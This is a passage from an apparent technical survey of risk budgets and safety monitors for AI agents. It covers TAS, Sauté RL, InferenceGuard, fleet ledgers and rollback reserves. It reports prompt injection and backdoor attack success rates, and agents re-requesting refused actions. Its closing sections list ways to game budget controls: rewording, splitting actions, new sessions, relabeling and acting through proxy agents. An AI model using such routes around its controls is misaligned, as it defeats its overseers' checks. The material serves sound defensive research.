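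DreamGuard was trained and calibrated on the SafetyDrift dataset, where it caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. Every such percentage reported for SafetyDrift is a multiple of 1/27, so the test probably had 27 runs of each kind. With one miss in 27, the true miss rate could be as high as 16%. On three other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, DreamGuard missed 23% to 26% of unsafe runs. False alarms also rose, to 29.4% on one benchmark, so even the false-alarm rate, which had been calibrated, didn't carry over.

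*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on the right quantity, the share of proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. A model scores each action that a phone agent proposes, and the threshold on that score is set to limit this share. But the limit tested was 5%, with 1,075 calibration cases. An agent at that limit would take an average of ten harmful actions in a 200-step episode. A limit of 0.005% would again need 19,999 cases.

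The 5% limit was also easy to meet. On the harmful tasks, CORA's harm rate was 4.4%, but AutoGLM, the phone agent it guards, had a rate of 3.6% with no guard. CORA was much better at choosing when to intervene, which is useful but weak evidence that the risk bound had any effect.

### Do models act on the risk they state?

Suppose a model did have a good estimate. It might still ignore it when deciding whether to act. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with questions that a model could answer or decline. A correct answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer cost λ points. A model with confidence c gains from answering only if

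$$c - (1-c)\lambda \ge 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} .$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the model should answer when it is at least 50% sure. If the penalty is 100, it should be at least 99% sure. The researchers varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, but the models kept answering nearly everything, including very hard questions that they mostly got wrong. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding didn't help.

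When Wang, Zhou and colleagues applied the formula themselves, using each model's stated confidence, all ten models lost fewer points on the hardest test. GPT-5-mini's average score at high penalties improved from −0.54 to −0.09. But no model scored above zero, so never answering would have beaten them all. Applying the formula this way corrected the decisions, but the confidence figures it used were still much too high.

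Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found the same insensitivity in small open models, where it is easy to mistake for caution. Telling the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. Moon also tried applying an outside threshold to recalibrated confidence. When this method was calibrated on one set of questions and tested on another, it did worse than simply inviting the models to abstain, at a required confidence of 75%.

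There is some evidence on the other side. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds that stated confidence helps predict when each of four models will decline to answer. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that they refused more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not nearly often enough. When answering science questions could only lose points, the models should have declined all of them but declined only 6% to 42%.

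The same models declined 93% to 99% of the time when the choice was a plain gamble on which of four boxes held a prize. In a check of 100 responses of each kind, the models worked out expected values in 95 of the gambles but only 4 of the science questions. So they can do the calculation, but they rarely do it in the middle of another task.

A separate program can compare each action's estimated risk with the remaining risk budget, as Wang's governor does, so the agent never has to decide how cautious to be. This check is easy to make, but it still requires a risk estimate for each action.

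### Risk classes

The designer can sort actions into a few classes and give each class one cautious charge, instead of asking for a separate probability for each action. For the coding agent, the charges could be nothing for sandboxed work, 0.024% for a reversible change and 0.2% for each kind of grave action. A fixed rule can assign the class from facts such as the tool, the target and the age of the last backup, so nobody has to rely on a model's judgment.

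Evidence for these charges could conceivably be collected. The reversible changes need about 12,750 trials without a violation, which 750 repairs would supply. Each kind of grave action needs 1,500, so if every repair includes one of each, 1,500 repairs without a violation would support the whole scheme. But if each repair is counted as one trial, the same 1,500 repairs would support a bound of 0.2% for an entire repair, one-fifth of the 1% obtained by adding up the classes. Classes are therefore useful mainly for jobs that combine familiar actions in new ways.

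The risk of an individual action can also be far from its class average. If one migration in ten carries all the risk, a class average of 0.2% means a 2% risk for those migrations. Splitting the class into ten parts would identify them, but each part would need its own 1,500 trials. Where there are no records, someone has to guess, and the experts' estimates for the Antarctic submarine differed by a factor of about two.

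### Margins and rehearsals

Another remedy is to deduct more than the estimate from the budget. An operator who has seen one violation in 1,000 trials can deduct the 95% upper bound, 0.47%, instead of the observed 0.1%. This is sound, but it uses up the budget quickly. If the designer triples the migration's 0.2% to be safe, and does the same for the other two grave actions, the total is 1.8% and the agent can carry out only one of them. The right multiple is also hard to know. Kaddour and colleagues' results would suggest about 3.4 for the worst model, but those results concern failures that happened most of the time, and there is no reason to assume the same factor applies to an event with a probability of 0.2%.

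The agent can also rehearse the migration on a copy of the database. If rehearsals catch 80% of harmful migrations, a clean rehearsal lowers a 1% risk to about 0.2%. But repeating the rehearsal 1,500 times doesn't provide 1,500 independent trials, because the same migration on the same data will mostly do the same thing. The remaining risk is that production differs from the copy, and the only evidence on that comes from migrations that passed a rehearsal and then ran in production.

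Rehearsals can also test the agent itself, which may choose differently each time it runs. In *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests does harm only in rare runs, which a small sample is likely to miss. Their program, BOA, searches for those runs by building a tree of what the agent could do next, exploring the branches that look most dangerous and dropping any that are too unlikely. On four open models, it found unsafe runs that the usual tests missed.

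BOA defines its safety score as the share of probability that falls on safe runs, among runs above a chosen likelihood. This is close to what a ledger requires, but it leaves out the runs below the cutoff, which are individually unlikely but may be very numerous. In the experiments, the score is the fraction of explored runs that a judging model classifies as safe. Because the search targets unsafe runs, that fraction doesn't measure the agent's risk in normal use. A search of this kind can show that an estimate of zero is wrong, but it can't yet determine whether the right figure is 0.2% or 0.02%.

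### Human review

Human review of the grave actions looks better in theory than any of these, provided the risk estimate includes the reviewers' mistakes. Suppose 1% of the grave actions the agent proposes would do lasting damage. Trained people missed about 11% of the risky steps in *HINTBench*. At that miss rate, each approved action carries a risk of about 0.11%, and all three together carry about 0.33%, well within the 0.6% set aside for them.

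Real reviewers will probably do worse. The people in that test had trained alongside the benchmark's annotators and were judging finished runs. The benchmark also left out the 29% of candidate cases on which its annotators disagreed. Ordinary users become less attentive the more requests they see, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. If reviewers miss half the harmful actions, the three actions carry a 1.5% risk. The 0.6% is enough only if reviewers miss no more than about a fifth. Reviewers also never see a grave action that the screening program has rated harmless.

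But measuring a miss rate takes far fewer cases than measuring the rate of a rare disaster. An operator can slip harmful migrations into the review queue, with the connection to production disabled, and count how many get through. If reviewers catch 14 out of 14, the operator can be 95% confident that they miss less than a fifth. Another 300 real proposals, none of them harmful, would support the assumption that at most 1% are harmful. Multiplying the two limits gives the migration's 0.2% from 314 cases instead of 1,500, though with only about 90% confidence that both limits hold. However, someone has to invent the 14 harmful migrations, and reviewers may be better at spotting the mistakes people think of than the ones agents make.

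## What have experiments with shared budgets on language-model systems found?

Several groups have built language-model systems that share one budget across many steps. Most of these systems budget something easier to measure than the probability of a rare disaster, such as a risk score or the distance from a trusted model. Some of the results are good, but the owner can't tell from a budget in those units how likely a violation is.

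### Scoring a step

Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety (TAS), which Pan and colleagues published in November 2026, is the closest thing to a working risk ledger for language-model agents. It gives each episode a risk budget of 20 points.

A set of rules assigns points to each tool call. Based on certain words in the call, the rules place it in one of four classes, with a base of 0.5 points for low risk, 2 for medium, 6 for high and 12 for critical. They multiply the base by a factor that runs from 0.8 for reading to 2.2 for an irreversible action. The total also rises if the call reaches outside the organisation or contains personal data or passwords. A small language model, GPT-5-mini, then reads the call and its context and gives a separate risk score, which TAS combines with the rule-based total.

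Under the rules alone, reading a log uses 0.4 points and deleting old backups uses about 13, so the budget allows one deletion but not 51 log reads. If the coding agent's 180 reads and sandbox trials each used 0.4 points, they would total 72 points, more than three times the budget. Progressive Risk Vesting avoids this by not counting sandboxed work against the budget.

### Measuring the tail

How much of the risk budget a step uses depends on its outcome, so before allowing an action, TAS has the agent's language model generate 200 possible outcomes and then scores each one. Most will usually be harmless, and a plain average could hide the few that aren't.

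Risk managers have several measures for such cases. The *value-at-risk* at the 5% level is the smallest cost that at most 5% of outcomes exceed, regardless of how far they exceed it. The *conditional value-at-risk* is the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes, so it rises when those outcomes get worse. A *spectral risk measure* is a weighted average of costs that can give the very worst outcomes more weight than less bad ones.

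TAS uses a spectral measure. It sorts the 200 costs from lowest to highest, keeps the 190th to the 200th, and computes

$$M = \sum_{j=190}^{200} w_j\,c_{(j)}, \qquad w_j \propto e^{\,j/200},$$

where c₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th lowest cost and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the coding agent has used 11 of its 20 points and plans to run a clean-up script. Of the 200 candidate outcomes, 189 would use 1 point each, six would use 6 and five would use 18 (all figures are invented).

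| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Average of all 200 outcomes | 1.58 |
| Value-at-risk at the 5% level | 6 |
| Plain average of the 11 worst | 11.45 |
| Weighted average of the 11 worst (TAS) | 11.54 |

The agent has 9 points left. A check on the average or the value-at-risk would let the script run, but TAS blocks it because its tail risk, 11.54, exceeds 9. TAS returns the agent to its state before the proposal, rules out the script and requests another action. If three retries also fail, it gives a fixed safe reply and ends the episode. If the tail risk had been exactly 9, TAS would have allowed the script and then stopped.

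Here the worst outcome gets only 5% more weight than the mildest of the 11, so the measure is almost the same as the conditional value-at-risk.

### What TAS deducts

When TAS allows an action, it deducts the actual harm from the budget, not the tail risk it calculated beforehand. Wang's governor keeps the full deduction even if no harm follows.

Suppose the agent proposes the clean-up script at the start of the episode, with all 20 points left. The script passes and usually uses 1 point. As long as nothing goes wrong, the agent can run it again nine times before the balance falls too low. If the agent keeps running the script until TAS stops it, it uses more than 20 points in about 11% of episodes.

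So the check at each step doesn't enforce Pan and colleagues' limit for the whole episode, which requires the tail average of the total cost to stay within the budget. In this example, more than 5% of episodes end over budget, so the average of the worst 5% must be over budget too. If the samples are representative, the check does ensure that each action has at most about a 5% chance of exceeding the remaining budget. This is still a per-step limit, though it gets harder to meet as the remaining budget shrinks.

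The samples may not be representative either. They come from the agent's own model, so they will probably miss a surprise in the production database that the model is unlikely to generate.

### How many attacks it stopped

Pan and colleagues tested TAS mainly against attackers who try to make an agent misuse its tools. A *direct prompt injection* puts the attacker's instructions in the request to the agent. An *indirect* one puts them in material that the agent reads while working. A *backdoor* attack inserts a hidden trigger that changes how the agent plans. Agent Security Bench covers all three, and its figures below are averages over Llama3-70B, Qwen2-72B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

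| Test | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, TAS | Task success, no defence | Task success, TAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench, direct | 76.9% | 45.2% | 61.8% | 63.6% |
| Agent Security Bench, indirect | 48.6% | 29.7% | 61.8% | 63.6% |
| Agent Security Bench, backdoor | 85.2% | 35.2% | 61.8% | 63.6% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 47.5% | 3.9% | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 1.4% | 76.9% | 76.4% |

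These are large reductions with almost no loss of useful work, though smaller than the paper's text suggests. Pan and colleagues put the average improvement at 48% for direct attacks and 70% for indirect ones, but the figures calculated from their own averages are 41% and 39%. On AgentDojo with GPT-5.2, a rival system, GuardAgent, let through 1.4% of attacks, about as few as TAS, but its task success fell to 50%, and TAS blocked much less legitimate work there. TAS uses 2.34 times as much computation as an undefended agent, mostly for the sampling.

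Nearly half of the direct attacks on Agent Security Bench still succeeded, including 48.4% of those on GPT-5.2, the newest model tested. Every one of those episodes contained an attack, so episode risk also depends on how often attacks occur. A 45% success rate would add about 0.05 percentage points to the episode risk if one repair in a thousand met such an attack, and 4.5 points if one in ten did, which would exceed a 1% budget by itself.

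### Does sharing the budget help?

Removing the budget check raised the success rate of direct attacks on Llama3-70B from 43.5% to 87.75%, the same as with no defence. This shows that TAS has to be able to refuse actions, but not that the budget has to be shared, because removing the check removes all refusals at once. Comparing TAS with a version that uses the same scoring but a separate limit on each step would show whether sharing is necessary.

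The paper's closest comparison to a system without the shared budget is a version that ignores how risk passes from one step to the next. Averaged over the four models, 57% of direct attacks succeeded against that version, compared with 45% against the full system and 77% with no defence. The version therefore kept about three-fifths of the full system's reduction in successful attacks. It isn't clear that this version removes the shared budget, so the result is only suggestive evidence of how much the budget contributes.

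Some of the other component tests are hard to explain. Direct attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 81% of the time without the budget check, but only 70% of the time with no defence. Removing the spectral weights raised the success rate of direct attacks on Llama3-70B by seven percentage points and cut the model's task success from 58% to 48%. Those weights change the risk score by less than 1% in the worked step above, so the test may have changed something else too.

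Pan and colleagues chose the budget of 20 after comparing safety and task success at budgets from 5 to 10,000. They ran this comparison on the same kind of direct attacks for which they then report results. The prompt for the scoring model also has an optional slot for the attacker's goal. If they filled this slot during the tests, the scoring model had information that a deployed system wouldn't have.

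The main limitation is that the budget's points can't be converted into a δ. With the same budget of 20 points, attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 1.4% of the time in one test and 48.4% in another. The paper also doesn't measure how well the scores track real risk. It reports false alarm and miss rates for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, but these are just the task failure rate and the attack success rate under other names.

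### Choosing a path through several agents

In *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, Shabadi and Alur (2025) budget a probability. They study how to choose which agents should carry out a job when several sequences of agents could do it. They represent the options as a graph in which each link is an agent and each path from start to finish is a complete plan. For example, a drone might reach a target room by either of two routes, with a separately trained agent for each leg.

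Here, each agent's loss measures how close the drone comes to an obstacle. A path's loss is the worst loss on any leg, because one collision ruins the flight. Earlier planners fixed what counts as a violation and limited its probability. Shabadi and Alur instead fix the probability δ and look for the path with the lowest value-at-risk, which for the drone is the path that keeps the widest clearance in all but a fraction δ of flights.

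Let Rᵢ be the loss of agent i, and let VaR_δ be the value-at-risk at level δ. If the allowances δᵢ add up to δ, the union bound gives

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{\delta}\bigl[\max(R_1,\dots,R_m)\bigr] \;\le\; \max_i \mathrm{VaR}_{\delta_i}[R_i] .$$

How the allowances are divided matters here as well. Suppose a drone crosses a cluttered room and then an open one, with a total δ of 10%, and that tests give these clearances:

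| Allowance for the room | Clearance kept in the cluttered room | Clearance kept in the open room |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 m | 0.9 m |
| 5% | 0.5 m | 1.2 m |
| 9% | 0.8 m | 1.3 m |

An equal split guarantees only 0.5 m, because the cluttered room sets the limit. Giving 9% to the cluttered room and 1% to the open one guarantees 0.8 m.

The algorithm divides δ into equal units, often 100. It keeps the best partial path for each junction in the graph and each number of units used so far. To extend a path by one agent, it runs that agent repeatedly from the states in which the previous agent finished, then estimates the value-at-risk from the sampled losses. This avoids testing every complete path, of which there may be exponentially many.

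Shabadi and Alur tested the algorithm on simulated navigation, robot-arm and box-moving tasks, using 10,000 samples and agents trained by reinforcement learning. It chose the same path as an exhaustive search every time, and its risk estimates were within a couple of percentage points of the exhaustive ones. On a path of eight agents with δ at 10%, it gave individual agents between 0% and 2.3%, whereas an equal split would have given each 1.25%. In fresh runs, losses exceeded the estimated limit about 9% of the time, so most of the 10% budget was used. The estimates also stayed close on simulated paths of up to 40 agents.

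The proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. The total risk is at most δ plus a sampling error of

$$\gamma = |V|\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2(d+1)^2|V|^2}{\beta}} ,$$

where |V| is the number of junctions, n the number of samples, d the number of budget units and β the chance that the guarantee fails. A path of eight agents has at least nine junctions. With 10,000 samples, 100 units and a β of 5%, γ is then about 26 percentage points, so a 10% budget comes with a proven limit of 36%. Reducing γ to one point would take about 7 million samples at each stage. An agent whose violations have to stay below 0.2% would need far more than that.

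Like any union bound, this limit also holds when losses are correlated, but it can then be too cautious. When losses are independent, it overstates the total risk by at most about δ²/2, which is half a percentage point for a 10% budget. In an artificial test, the estimates stayed reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 but became far too cautious when the losses always moved together.

The tests used no language-model agents, but Shabadi and Alur sketch an example in which two such agents fetch data and plot it, and the loss is the amount of invented information. They concede that a judging model or a person would have to score that loss, with some expense and error.

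### A budget that can be computed exactly

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) spreads one budget over the tokens (words or parts of words) of a text, with each token as one step. The goal is to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted books it has memorised. The method pairs this capable but risky model with a smaller, safe one trained only on openly licensed text. The budget limits how far the whole text may depart from what the safe model would write.

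The measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the distribution from which the system picks its next token and p_s is the safe model's distribution, the divergence is

$$D(p\,\|\,p_s) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_s(y)} .$$

The divergence between two models is zero when they are identical. At each token, the system uses the blend of the two models that stays closest to the risky one while keeping the divergence within the current allowance.

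If the text has a total budget K and at most T tokens, the basic allowance is k = K/T per token. Unspent allowance carries forward. With t counted from zero, the allowance for token t is

$$k_t = \max\Bigl(0,\; (t+1)\,k - \sum_{i<t} a_i - \text{debt}\Bigr),$$

where aᵢ is the divergence actually spent on token i. The *debt* is a deduction made before writing begins. It is larger when the risky model finds parts of the prompt much more predictable than the safe model does, as it would with the opening line of a novel it has memorised.

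Suppose k is 1 and the debt is 3. The first three tokens get no allowance, so they come from the safe model alone. The fourth gets 1. If it uses only 0.2, the fifth gets 1.8.

The proof is short because the divergence of a whole text equals the expected sum of the divergences of its tokens. Because this is an equality, the system loses none of its budget to a union bound. It also has both models' probabilities for every possible next token, so it can calculate each aᵢ exactly. Of the other systems here, only those that simply count steps or tokens can measure their budget use as accurately.

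He and colleagues tested six pairs of models and looked for the best text each method could produce while removing at least 75% of the excess copying. When they blended Llama 3.1 70B, the risky model, with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters, 53% of the factual claims in the blended model's biographies were correct. The figure was 9% for the safe model alone and 44% for the best rival method. The blended model ran only 1.1 times slower than the risky model.

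They also compared three ways of spreading the same budget, which is more direct evidence on allocation than anything in the TAS paper. Carrying unspent allowance forward gave a better balance of safety and quality than a fixed allowance per token. It also beat a lump sum, where the system uses the risky model freely until the budget runs out and then switches to the safe one. The lump sum probably did worse because copying usually starts within the first few tokens, when that method doesn't restrict the risky model.

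Limiting the divergence from the safe model doesn't directly limit the probability of copying. Suppose the safe model would practically never reproduce a certain 200-token passage, with a probability of e⁻⁶⁰⁰. A total budget of 200, or 1 per token, still allows a system to reproduce the passage word for word about a third of the time. The token-by-token rule makes this much less likely, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that protection. The method also needs a trusted model to stay close to, and for a task like database migration, nobody has a model that is too weak to do the job but reliably avoids doing what it shouldn't.

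### Training with the balance in view

In all these systems a separate program keeps the accounts. The alternative is to make the remaining budget part of what the agent sees and train it to spend well. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, did this for agents that learn by trial and error. They add the remaining safety budget z to the agent's description of its situation and update it after each step:

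$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - \ell_t}{\gamma_\ell} .$$

Here ℓₜ is the safety cost of the step and γ_ℓ is a discount factor just below 1. Without discounting, this is plain subtraction. Once z falls below zero, every further step has an infinite cost, so the best policy never overspends whenever overspending can be avoided. In practice, training uses a large number instead of infinity.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. Their system, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network to predict, from the model's internal state and the remaining budget, whether an unfinished answer will end within budget. The system generates several continuations at a time and drops those predicted to exceed the budget. With a harm-score budget of 10, 91% of answers from Alpaca-7B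 stayed within budget, as did all answers from Beaver-7B, which had already had safety training.

"Almost surely" in the title means with probability one, and the theorem proves that an optimal policy stays within the limit with that probability. InferenceGuard only approximates that policy, and 9% of Alpaca's answers with InferenceGuard broke the limit.

For agents that take many steps, the best evidence comes from Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained two Qwen3.5 models to complete tasks by writing code, with a limit on steps, tokens or calls to other programs. The prompt showed the agent its total and remaining budget at every turn. With this information but no training, the larger model completed only 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026)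 likewise found that strong agents aren't necessarily good at predicting how much budget they still need.

Training with a penalty for exceeding the budget raised both task success within the budget and the share of runs that stayed within it. The agents also learned to fit more calls into each step when they had fewer steps. They made about 1.9 calls per step with a limit of 10 steps, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with a limit of 32. Agents trained only to complete the task made about one call per step whatever the limit.

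*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) criticises Sauté RL for treating all violations as equally bad, because an agent that has already overspent then learns little about how to do better. Lamb and colleagues tested both a flat penalty for any overspending and a penalty that also grew with the amount overspent. The flat penalty generally gave the best compliance, though no method kept every run within budget. Its success rate within the budget was on average 6 percentage points below that of the best method at each limit, compared with 2.9 points below for the growing penalty.

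An agent can count its steps exactly and knows at once when it has used one, but it gets no such feedback on risk, because an action with a 0.2% risk looks harmless 499 times out of 500. These results are therefore weak evidence that an agent could learn to ration risk. Even if an agent could, the results suggest having an outside program manage the remaining budget.

### One balance for a whole fleet

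A budget can also cover many agents. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation of purchasing agents, each of the 50 agents may place orders of up to $50,000, while their owner tolerates a total exposure of $250,000 a day. A price alert prompts all of them to buy. Every order passed the checks on individual agents, but the fleet exceeded the owner's limit in all 300 runs, with exposure averaging 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents, exposure was 48 times the limit.

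With a shared ledger, no run exceeded the limit. The ledger counted each order at its 95th-percentile loss, about 52% of the price, although the average loss was 25%. A full ledger therefore meant a real exposure of only about half the limit, and the ledger rejected 86% of the orders during the rush. A simpler control halted the fleet once reported losses reached the limit, but when reports were delayed, losses ended at 2.2 times the limit.

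The simulation shows the benefit of a single shared balance, but it includes no language models. The ledger can guarantee only that the declared charges stay within budget, and those charges could all be too low at once if the alert also makes losses harder to recover.

A single total can also hide a serious failure. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a 10% limit on the share of fields in an agent's tool calls that break a rule, where a field is one piece of a call, such as an address. In a prompt injection test with GPT-4o-mini, 2.9% of all fields broke the rule, yet the system let through every field the attackers targeted. With a separate limit for each kind of field, it let through none of them, which supports giving serious violations their own budget.

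### What each budget guarantees

| System | What it budgets | How it knows what has been spent | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Risk score, 20 points per episode | Rules and a scoring model | No limit on violations |
| Shabadi and Alur | Probability of a loss above some level | Sampled runs | The total probability, plus a sampling error |
| He and colleagues | Divergence from a safe model | Exact calculation | The divergence of the whole text |
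| Ji and colleagues | Harm score, 10 per answer | A trained scoring model | An optimal policy never overspends |
| Lamb and colleagues | Steps, tokens or calls | Counting | Nothing proved |
| Mohammadi and Bindschaedler | Money lost after attempts at recovery | Prices set for each type of action | Declared charges stay within the budget |

The systems that track exactly how much of their budget has been used are budgeting something other than harm. Shabadi and Alur do budget harm, as does Wang in Progressive Risk Vesting, but none of them has tested the method on working language-model agents. TAS has had by far the most realistic tests, but its guarantee is the weakest.

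A designer could give TAS a real probability limit without having to improve its scores, by calibrating the 20-point budget on complete past episodes, as Opoku and Banahene do with their whole-run score. But that limit would no longer hold once attackers changed their methods. The budget might also have to be so small that the agent could do very little, since 20 points still let through 45% of direct attacks.

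## How should an agent hold budget back for later steps, and how can the rule be gamed?

A risk ledger keeps the coding agent's total risk within 1%, but it approves requests in the order they arrive, without accounting for the steps that remain. Suppose the 17 reversible changes come before the three grave actions, and each change carries a risk of 0.05% after a quick check. A slower check would lower that risk, but the agent has no reason to run one, because all 17 changes fit within the budget, using 0.85% in total. The migration, the deployment and the deletion need 0.2% each, so the remaining 0.15% isn't enough for any of them, and the agent can't finish the repair.

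### Reservations and rising prices

The designer can prevent this by reserving 0.2% for each grave action before the run starts. That leaves 0.4% to share equally among the 17 changes, so the agent has to check them more carefully. If the repair doesn't need the deletion, the 0.2% reserved for it returns to the shared balance. This differs from refunding a risk that turned out well, because the agent never took the risk.

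Another option is to charge a risk price that rises as the balance b falls. With the checking costs used earlier (k is 1 for a change and 5 for a grave action), the designer could set

$$\lambda(b) = \frac{32}{b}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \delta_i = \frac{k_i}{\lambda(b)} = \frac{k_i\,b}{32} .$$

Each change then takes 1/32 of the remaining budget, which is 0.031% for the first and 0.019% for the seventeenth. After all 17, 0.58% is left. If nobody can get the risk of a grave action below 0.2%, two of the three still fit, provided the first is worth 11 units of checking and the second is worth 17.

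The rules differ more when the plan turns out longer than expected. The table shows what happens if the repair needs 34 changes instead of 17, with the grave actions still last.

| Rule | Grave actions that fit after 17 changes | Changes that fit if the repair needs 34 | Grave actions that then fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Reserve 0.2% for each grave action | 3 | 17 | 3 |
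| Rising price | 2 | 34 | 1 |
| Reserve for grave actions, rising price for changes | 3 | 34 | 3 |

In the last row, each change takes 1/17 of what remains of the 0.4%. This rule never quite uses up the budget, but it soon requires levels of safety that nobody can verify. The 34th change, for example, is allowed a risk of only 0.003%, and it would take over 90,000 clean trials to support a figure that low. When the agent can't verify that a change is safe enough, it has to move the work into a sandbox or stop.

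Reserving budget requires predicting which grave steps are coming, and agents predict their own work poorly. In the *BAGEN* tests, Lin and colleagues asked five models at every turn how much more of a resource, such as tokens or money, they would need to finish. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models guessed too low more often than too high. On runs that eventually failed, they mostly still predicted success after using 60% of the budget. It seems safer to base reservations on records of similar jobs than on the agent's own plan.

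### When little is left

An agent whose next action doesn't fit within the remaining budget can stop, ask a person or do something safer. Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety has the agent stop after three failed retries. A person can refuse the action or raise the budget, but an approved action still counts against the budget.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sorts actions into seven classes and specifies safer substitutes for actions that don't fit the budget. The agent records what a change to existing data would have been instead of making it, and logs a proposal to delete a table instead of deleting it. It drafts large payments for approval and refers commitments to outsiders to a person. Reads, additions and small payments go ahead without a charge. These substitutes are safe, but they mostly postpone the work. For the coding agent, moving the old backups to cheaper storage would be more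 useful than logging a proposal to delete them.

Agents don't always take the first refusal as final. Chen ran three models on two database tasks with a budget too small for the risky action. After the first refusal, the models made between 1.0 and 2.4 further charged requests on average, and the most persistent model on one task was the least persistent on the other. The test was small, with five runs per model on each task. Repeated requests matter if the risk estimates are noisy. If each rewording has an independent 5% chance of getting a mistakenly low estimate, three attempts have a 14% chance of getting at least one.

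### Reserving the way out

Stopping can be the most harmful choice. Suppose the migration has four stages, each with a risk of 0.05%, and the service can't run while the database is half converted. Undoing the work gets riskier as it proceeds:

| Stages completed | Budget used so far | Risk of rolling back | Total if the agent rolls back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
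| 3 | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| 4 | 0.20% | not needed | 0.20% |

An agent with 0.25% left in its risk budget can get stuck partway through a migration that needs only 0.2%. If the last stage turns out to be impossible, perhaps because the disk is full, the agent has 0.10% left but needs 0.15% to roll back, so the service stays down.

Huang and colleagues' planner checks before each stage that the remaining budget covers both the stage and a rollback from it. This avoids the trap but wastes budget. The agent completes two stages, finds that the remaining budget won't cover the third and a rollback from there, and undoes everything, having used 0.15% without achieving anything.

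So the agent should hold 0.30% before it starts, enough for the worst point in the table. If the migration succeeds, no rollback is needed and the extra 0.10% returns to the balance. The agent can't use that 0.10% for other actions until the migration finishes, which is a reason to run the migration early if the order is flexible.

### Charging for added risk

In Chen's scheme the substitute also determines the price. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, treats each action as something to insure. The charge is the risk the action adds compared with a *safe default*, a less committing action that the contract fixes in advance:

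$$c(a) = \rho(L \mid a) - \rho(L \mid a^0) .$$

Here L is the eventual loss, a⁰ is the safe default, and ρ turns an uncertain loss into a single number. If the result is negative, the charge is zero. Chen's standard choice is

$$\rho(L) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\gamma L}\bigr] ,$$

which gives large losses extra weight.

Suppose deleting the old backups has a 0.2% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and keeping them costs 1 in storage. With γ = 0.005, the deletion's risk is 51.7, although its average loss is 2. The charge is the deletion's risk minus the storage cost, or 50.7.

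The default has to be fixed in advance because an operator who chose it afterwards could make almost any action seem to add little risk. If the default had a 0.15% chance of the same loss, for example, the charge for the deletion would be only 11.7. When leaving a fault alone is dangerous, repairing it carries a small charge, which seems right for deciding whether to act. But the budget then covers only the risk that the agent adds, so the chance of a violation during the episode could be much higher than the budget suggests.

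Like Wang's governor, the gate deducts an upper bound on each charge in advance. If all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − β, then the true charges of the executed actions total no more than the starting budget with at least that probability. Chen doesn't claim that this improves outcomes overall. For example, an agent with no safer substitute might refuse to work.

The designer then has to divide β among the charges, which is the same allocation problem one level down. *Insuring Every Action* splits it equally and suggests that operators could give more to early or late actions, but doesn't test either option.

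### Splitting an action into pieces

If small actions are free, an agent or its operator can avoid the charge by breaking a large action into small ones. Chen prevents this by charging for the change in a running total. Let E be the exposure so far, such as the money refunded to one customer this month, and let Φ(E) be the total charge for that exposure. An action that adds e costs Φ(E + e) − Φ(E). Over a series of actions the intermediate terms cancel:

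$$\sum_t \bigl[\Phi(E_{t+1}) - \Phi(E_t)\bigr] = \Phi(E_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(E_{\text{start}}) .$$

The total charge depends only on where the exposure starts and ends. The result assumes that the expected harm also depends only on total exposure, not on the order of the actions.

In one of Chen's tests, the first $50 uses none of the risk budget and each further dollar uses 1.5 units. A $500 refund would use 675 units, which exceeds the budget of 500. If the program looks at each action separately, the agent can pay out the same $500 as ten $50 coupons without using any of the budget. With a running total, the first coupon uses nothing and the other nine use 75 units each, so the ten also use 675. The agent could still issue seven coupons within the budget, so Chen also calculates the total for the whole set before allowing any of them.

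The risk classes suggested earlier for the coding agent have the opposite weakness. A flat charge of 0.024% per change gives the agent no reason to split its work, but it rewards merging, because a single script that makes 50 changes would use only as much of the budget as one edit. A running total fixes this too, if the designer can measure exposure, for example by counting the records the script could alter.

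### New sessions, new labels and proxy agents

The no-splitting result holds only within a *boundary*, the set of actions that share one running total. Chen lists ways around it, including opening new sessions, relabeling the same action and acting through another agent.

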